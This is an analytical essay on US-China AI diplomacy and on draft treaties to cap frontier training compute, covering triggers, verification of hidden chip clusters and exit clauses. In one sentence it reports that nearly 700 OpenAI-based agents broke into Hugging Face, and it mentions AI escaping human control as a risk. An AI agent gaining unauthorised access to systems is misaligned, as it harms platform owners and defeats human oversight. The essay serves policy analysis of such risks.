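At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements. The two match closely, although the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both describe talks and a planned channel, which makes this a light political commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report.

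In mid-November the US-China AI incident channel was not yet working, and senior officials still contacted each other directly, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This summer nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, which would meet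 Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. An oral agreement can bind states, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements but does not affect the legal force of others. A court would still need to know what the presidents said and whether they meant to create a legal duty, and Bessent's summary does not establish either. It also leaves "involved" undefined, so the term covers an officer who switches on a weapons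 system each morning as well as one who approves every target.

Xi had said at the White House in September that AI development should always be under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His statement is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm an agreement about military decisions. A drafter should assume that the November understanding creates no legal duty.

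The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it, so no single state can block its entry into force. This condition had not been met at the end of 2025, and the convention can bind only states that ratify it.

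The convention is the only one of these arrangements designed to create legal duties, but those duties are poorly suited to slowing a race. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government could comply fully and still let its companies train models of any size. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. China took no part in the negotiations.

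### Two proposals for a limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe, possibly for decades.

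The draft would bar each party from allowing a training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each party would also have 120 days to move every group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The unit is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

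The draft has no clause on entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from that date. Without one, the default rule in treaty law would give every government that took part in the negotiations a veto. The agreement can't operate without the two large powers, since inspectors from both must approve training runs and both sit on the council that runs it. A clause requiring only their consent would make that dependence explicit and avoid accidentally giving other governments a veto.

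States outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, the parties could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state outside the agreement. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and building a data centre is hard to describe as one.

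Verification would combine permanent inspectors at declared sites, each country's own intelligence, protection for whistleblowers and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year. Inspectors would get access to suspected sites within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, so the United States and China, the two countries most capable of running a secret project, would be the only ones able to block inspections of their own territory.

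The draft treaty has no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, on the same grounds as under New START, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would also remain exposed to strikes. For the United States or China, joining on these terms comes close to promising never to leave. A government that wanted to leave might find it easier to break the treaty openly than to withdraw.

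Finke focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have already signed up to a similar limit on computing power, so the proposal also has no rule for entry into force. Finke expects these states to press outsiders to join. To be cautious, Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply.

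The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build, and the parties need to be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

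Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limit stays in place until the council agrees to change it, so either large power can block a change. Under Finke's proposal, the limit ends unless the parties reach an agreement. A government that fears AI more than falling behind should prefer the first rule, and one that fears falling behind more should prefer the second. If the two largest states differ on this, they may find it harder to agree on how the limit ends than on the limit itself.

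### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government wants a halt, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They also describe how governments could reach the treaty in stages, starting with declarations and shared information, then secure channels and advance notice of large training runs. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a channel but not on advance notice. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence (VOA). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow (VOA). This sequence is for willing governments, and it leaves open how they would become willing.

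Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is more obviously dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such models exist, limiting training is no longer enough, and inspectors would have to monitor how people use the models, which is much more intrusive. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also weakens the case for adopting their draft later. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing AI could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By March 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain in their output from AI. If they were even roughly right, a treaty that monitored only training would miss more than it would have a year earlier.

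The most unusual part of the draft is its ban on research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, with exceptions for uses such as medicine. The ban is based on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 operations when the treaty began would need only 10^22 after about four years, and could then be trained without an inspector's approval. The same estimate is a problem for Finke's proposal, because the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. Finke accepts that a limit on computing power alone would not stop progress.

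Enforcing the research ban might mean interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, and critics can reasonably fear that governments would abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That reply works for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. The draft requires that reports protect researchers' privacy, but stronger safeguards against government misuse appear only as suggestions in the commentary.

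Finke's proposal depends on finding conditions that nobody can yet state precisely. A fixed date is easy to check but reveals little about whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better measure, but governments may disagree about how much progress is enough. Counting accidents would be worse, since anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause some. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers, but that views will converge as the risks become clearer. If they don't, the agreement could expire after developers had spent five years preparing for its end.

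### A trigger for five states

Neither proposal specifies whose consent should start the duty. In a hypothetical example, five states hold all the computing power suitable for training frontier models: A has 55 percent, B 25, C 10, D 6 and E 4. The agreement takes effect once at least three states that together hold a given share of the total have consented.

| Share required | Share that can stay outside | Who can block it alone |
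|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | A and B |
| 70% | 30% | A |
| 45% | 55% | Nobody |

With a threshold of 80 percent, the agreement can't take effect without B, because the other four states hold only 75 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, it can take effect without B if A, C and D all consent, and A would then be bound while B, its main rival, was not. With a threshold of 45 percent, B could also be bound without A, since the four smaller states could bring the agreement into effect on their own.

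The effect of B's absence depends on A's lead. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If A had that lead and stopped for twelve months while B continued at the same pace, B would finish five months ahead. A would probably refuse to ratify, and since A can also block the agreement at a 70 percent threshold, lowering the threshold would gain nothing. The lower threshold would work only if the duty was light or lasted much less than seven months.

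A treaty that uses a percentage must also specify how to count it. Suppose A's companies keep 11 of its 55 percentage points in data centres in C. If the treaty counts chips by location, C has 21 percent, which gives it a veto too under an 80 percent threshold. Nobody knows the true shares, either. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and that tenfold range is far too wide for a trigger that depends on a few percentage points.

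Under the three-state requirement, A and B must also wait for C, D or E to join, even though A and B already hold 80 percent between them. Each of the other three would rather another of them joined instead. It is simpler to name A and B and require only them. This gives them no additional veto, because each would have had one under any threshold that protected both.

### What inspectors would have to see

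Inspectors would have to find the chips and tell what they are being used for. Finding large data centres is the easiest part. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need roughly as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph the power lines. Intelligence services could also check factories that use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, in case one conceals a data centre.

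Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find clusters of different sizes and how long each would take to reach 10^24 operations. The table extends their figures to 10^26, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
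| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

These estimates come from supporters of a treaty, and no treaty inspectors have tested them. They still show why a stricter limit is harder to verify. Breaking a limit of 10^26 within a year takes about 3,200 H100-equivalents, which inspectors have some chance of finding. Only 32 are needed to break a limit of 10^24, and they could fit in an ordinary building.

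New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to print those processors. But China is building its own supply chain, and tracking new chips does not account for those that smugglers have already moved.

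It is much harder to tell what chips are doing. A data centre that runs an existing model for customers can use the same chips to train a new one. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables can largely prevent it, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors can also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that report their own use would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designs secure enough for rival states would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until such chips exist, inspectors have to be in the building, and a monthly visit to a site with 100,000 chips could miss a 12-day training run.

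### A draft in plain words

The draft below is for the five invented states and uses a limit of 10^26. A lower limit would do more to slow AI but would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters.

1. **Main duty.** "For twelve months, no party shall carry out or permit a training run of more than 10^26 operations, on its territory or by its companies abroad. All training that contributes to the same model counts as one run." The second sentence prevents a developer from splitting a large run into several small ones.
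2. **Trigger.** "The main duty begins for A and B on the same day, 30 days after both have ratified and the inspectors have confirmed that they can enter every site on both registers. If it has not begun within a year of the second signature, both states are released." The inspectors' confirmation gives neither state a new veto, because either could already block the agreement by not ratifying.
3. **Waiting period.** "Once both have signed, A and B shall exchange registers of every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, update them monthly and admit inspectors. Neither shall start a training run more than twice as large as its largest completed run. These duties end when the main duty begins, or after one year." Both states take on these duties provisionally and at the same moment, so neither restrains itself alone. The limit on new runs discourages a last-minute rush without stopping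 ordinary work.
4. **Verification.** "Inspectors shall be present at all times at every registered site. Linked sites count as one. A party may demand the inspection of any other site within 24 hours. The inspected state may object to an individual inspector but not to the inspection. No party shall punish a person for reporting a breach." Military sites will be the hardest to open. The parties could let inspectors count chips there without seeing what the chips are working on, provided that slow connections make large training runs impractical.
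5. **Exit.** "The main duty ends after twelve months unless the parties have ratified an extension two months earlier. A party may suspend it on 14 days' notice if the inspectors confirm that another party has broken it. If a non-party exceeds the limit, the parties shall meet within 14 days and may raise the limit to the same level. If they cannot agree, any party may leave on 30 days' notice." Disagreement therefore ends the duty, as in Finke's proposal. A would be unlikely to accept the opposite rule in an agreement whose inspections nobody has tried before.

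The draft doesn't restrict research. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a year of progress in training methods would have the same effect as tripling the limit. The agreement would therefore slow development without stopping it, and extending it at the same limit would be less effective each year.

### A hidden training project

Suppose B hides 4,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse. The chips would need nearly ten months to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. They alone would use as much electricity as about 4,000 American homes, which is noticeable but not unusual for an industrial site. If A has a 5 percent chance of finding the project each month, it has a 39 percent chance of finding it before the run reaches the limit.

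That is slightly more than the one-third that was enough to deter cheating in the two-developer game. But the game assumed that A would discover the cheating in time to catch up. Here, A has only a 14 percent chance of finding the project in the first three months, and if A found it in month nine, B would have nearly finished.

The register makes A's case easier to prove. Inspectors who find 4,000 unregistered chips don't need to know what the chips were doing, because leaving them off the register is already a breach. But clause 5 lets A suspend the main duty only if B breaks the limit, so A would stay bound even after inspectors found the chips. Clause 5 should cover unregistered sites as well. A small mistake in a register should not end the agreement, so the drafter could allow suspension only for unregistered sites with more than 3,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size that could break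 the limit within a year. B might then hide several smaller sites and link them, so the draft counts linked sites together.

The draft works less well if B cheats without a large training run, for example by using existing models to improve its training methods in secret. The text does not forbid this. Scher and colleagues would ban it, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice.

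### A state that joins late

A and B begin while C waits. C joins six months later, after training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Clause 1 then requires only six months of restraint from C, and C keeps a model that A and B were not allowed to build. D and E see this and decide to wait too.

The counting rule treats all training for the same model as one run. C's model is already over the limit, so C can't train it further. C can still sell access to it, so the draft needs another clause: "No party shall allow the sale on its territory of a model that exceeded the limit while the main duty was in force." C would then lose its largest markets until the agreement ended.

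A second addition would penalize states for waiting to join: "No party shall sell AI chips to a non-party, or rent it more than 1,000 H100-equivalents." Scher and colleagues would likewise let parties buy chips and normally deny them to outsiders. The clause would affect D and E more than C, which already has 10 percent of the computing power and could train for some time without new chips. If A and B can't tolerate what C could do in a year, they should name C in the trigger and accept that it will have a veto.

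### A new developer in a non-party state

F isn't on the list because it had almost no AI chips when the others signed. A company there now obtains 10,000 H100-equivalents and starts to build. If it matches the fastest construction so far, it finishes the data centre in four months and needs another four months to reach 10^26 operations. After those eight months, it has done no more than the parties are allowed to do. To reach 10^27 in the same time, it would need 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide and, under the new clause, hard to buy.

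Over twelve months, F is a small threat. Over five years, or without a ban on chip sales, it could overtake the parties. The meeting in clause 5 is meant for that case. If F exceeded the limit, A and B could raise the limit to F's level and keep their inspectors. If the duty lapsed automatically instead, one company in F could end the agreement for everyone. The draft leaves out military action because including it would give F a reason to hide its project and would not make an attack on F lawful.

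The ban on chip sales depends on governments that have little computing power of their own. The Netherlands could undermine it by selling chip-making machines to F, and Taiwan by selling chips, but neither would contribute much toward a trigger based on computing power, so each would have to accept the sales rule separately. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China claims it, but Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. International inspectors already work in Taiwan under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

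The United States already coordinates on supply chains with some of the countries that matter. In November it and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration committing them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, VOA reported. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed groupings. American controls also restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales between parties would normally go ahead, so a treaty on that model would end much of this policy. Washington may think this too large a concession, but Beijing has little reason to help keep chips from other countries while it can't freely buy them itself.
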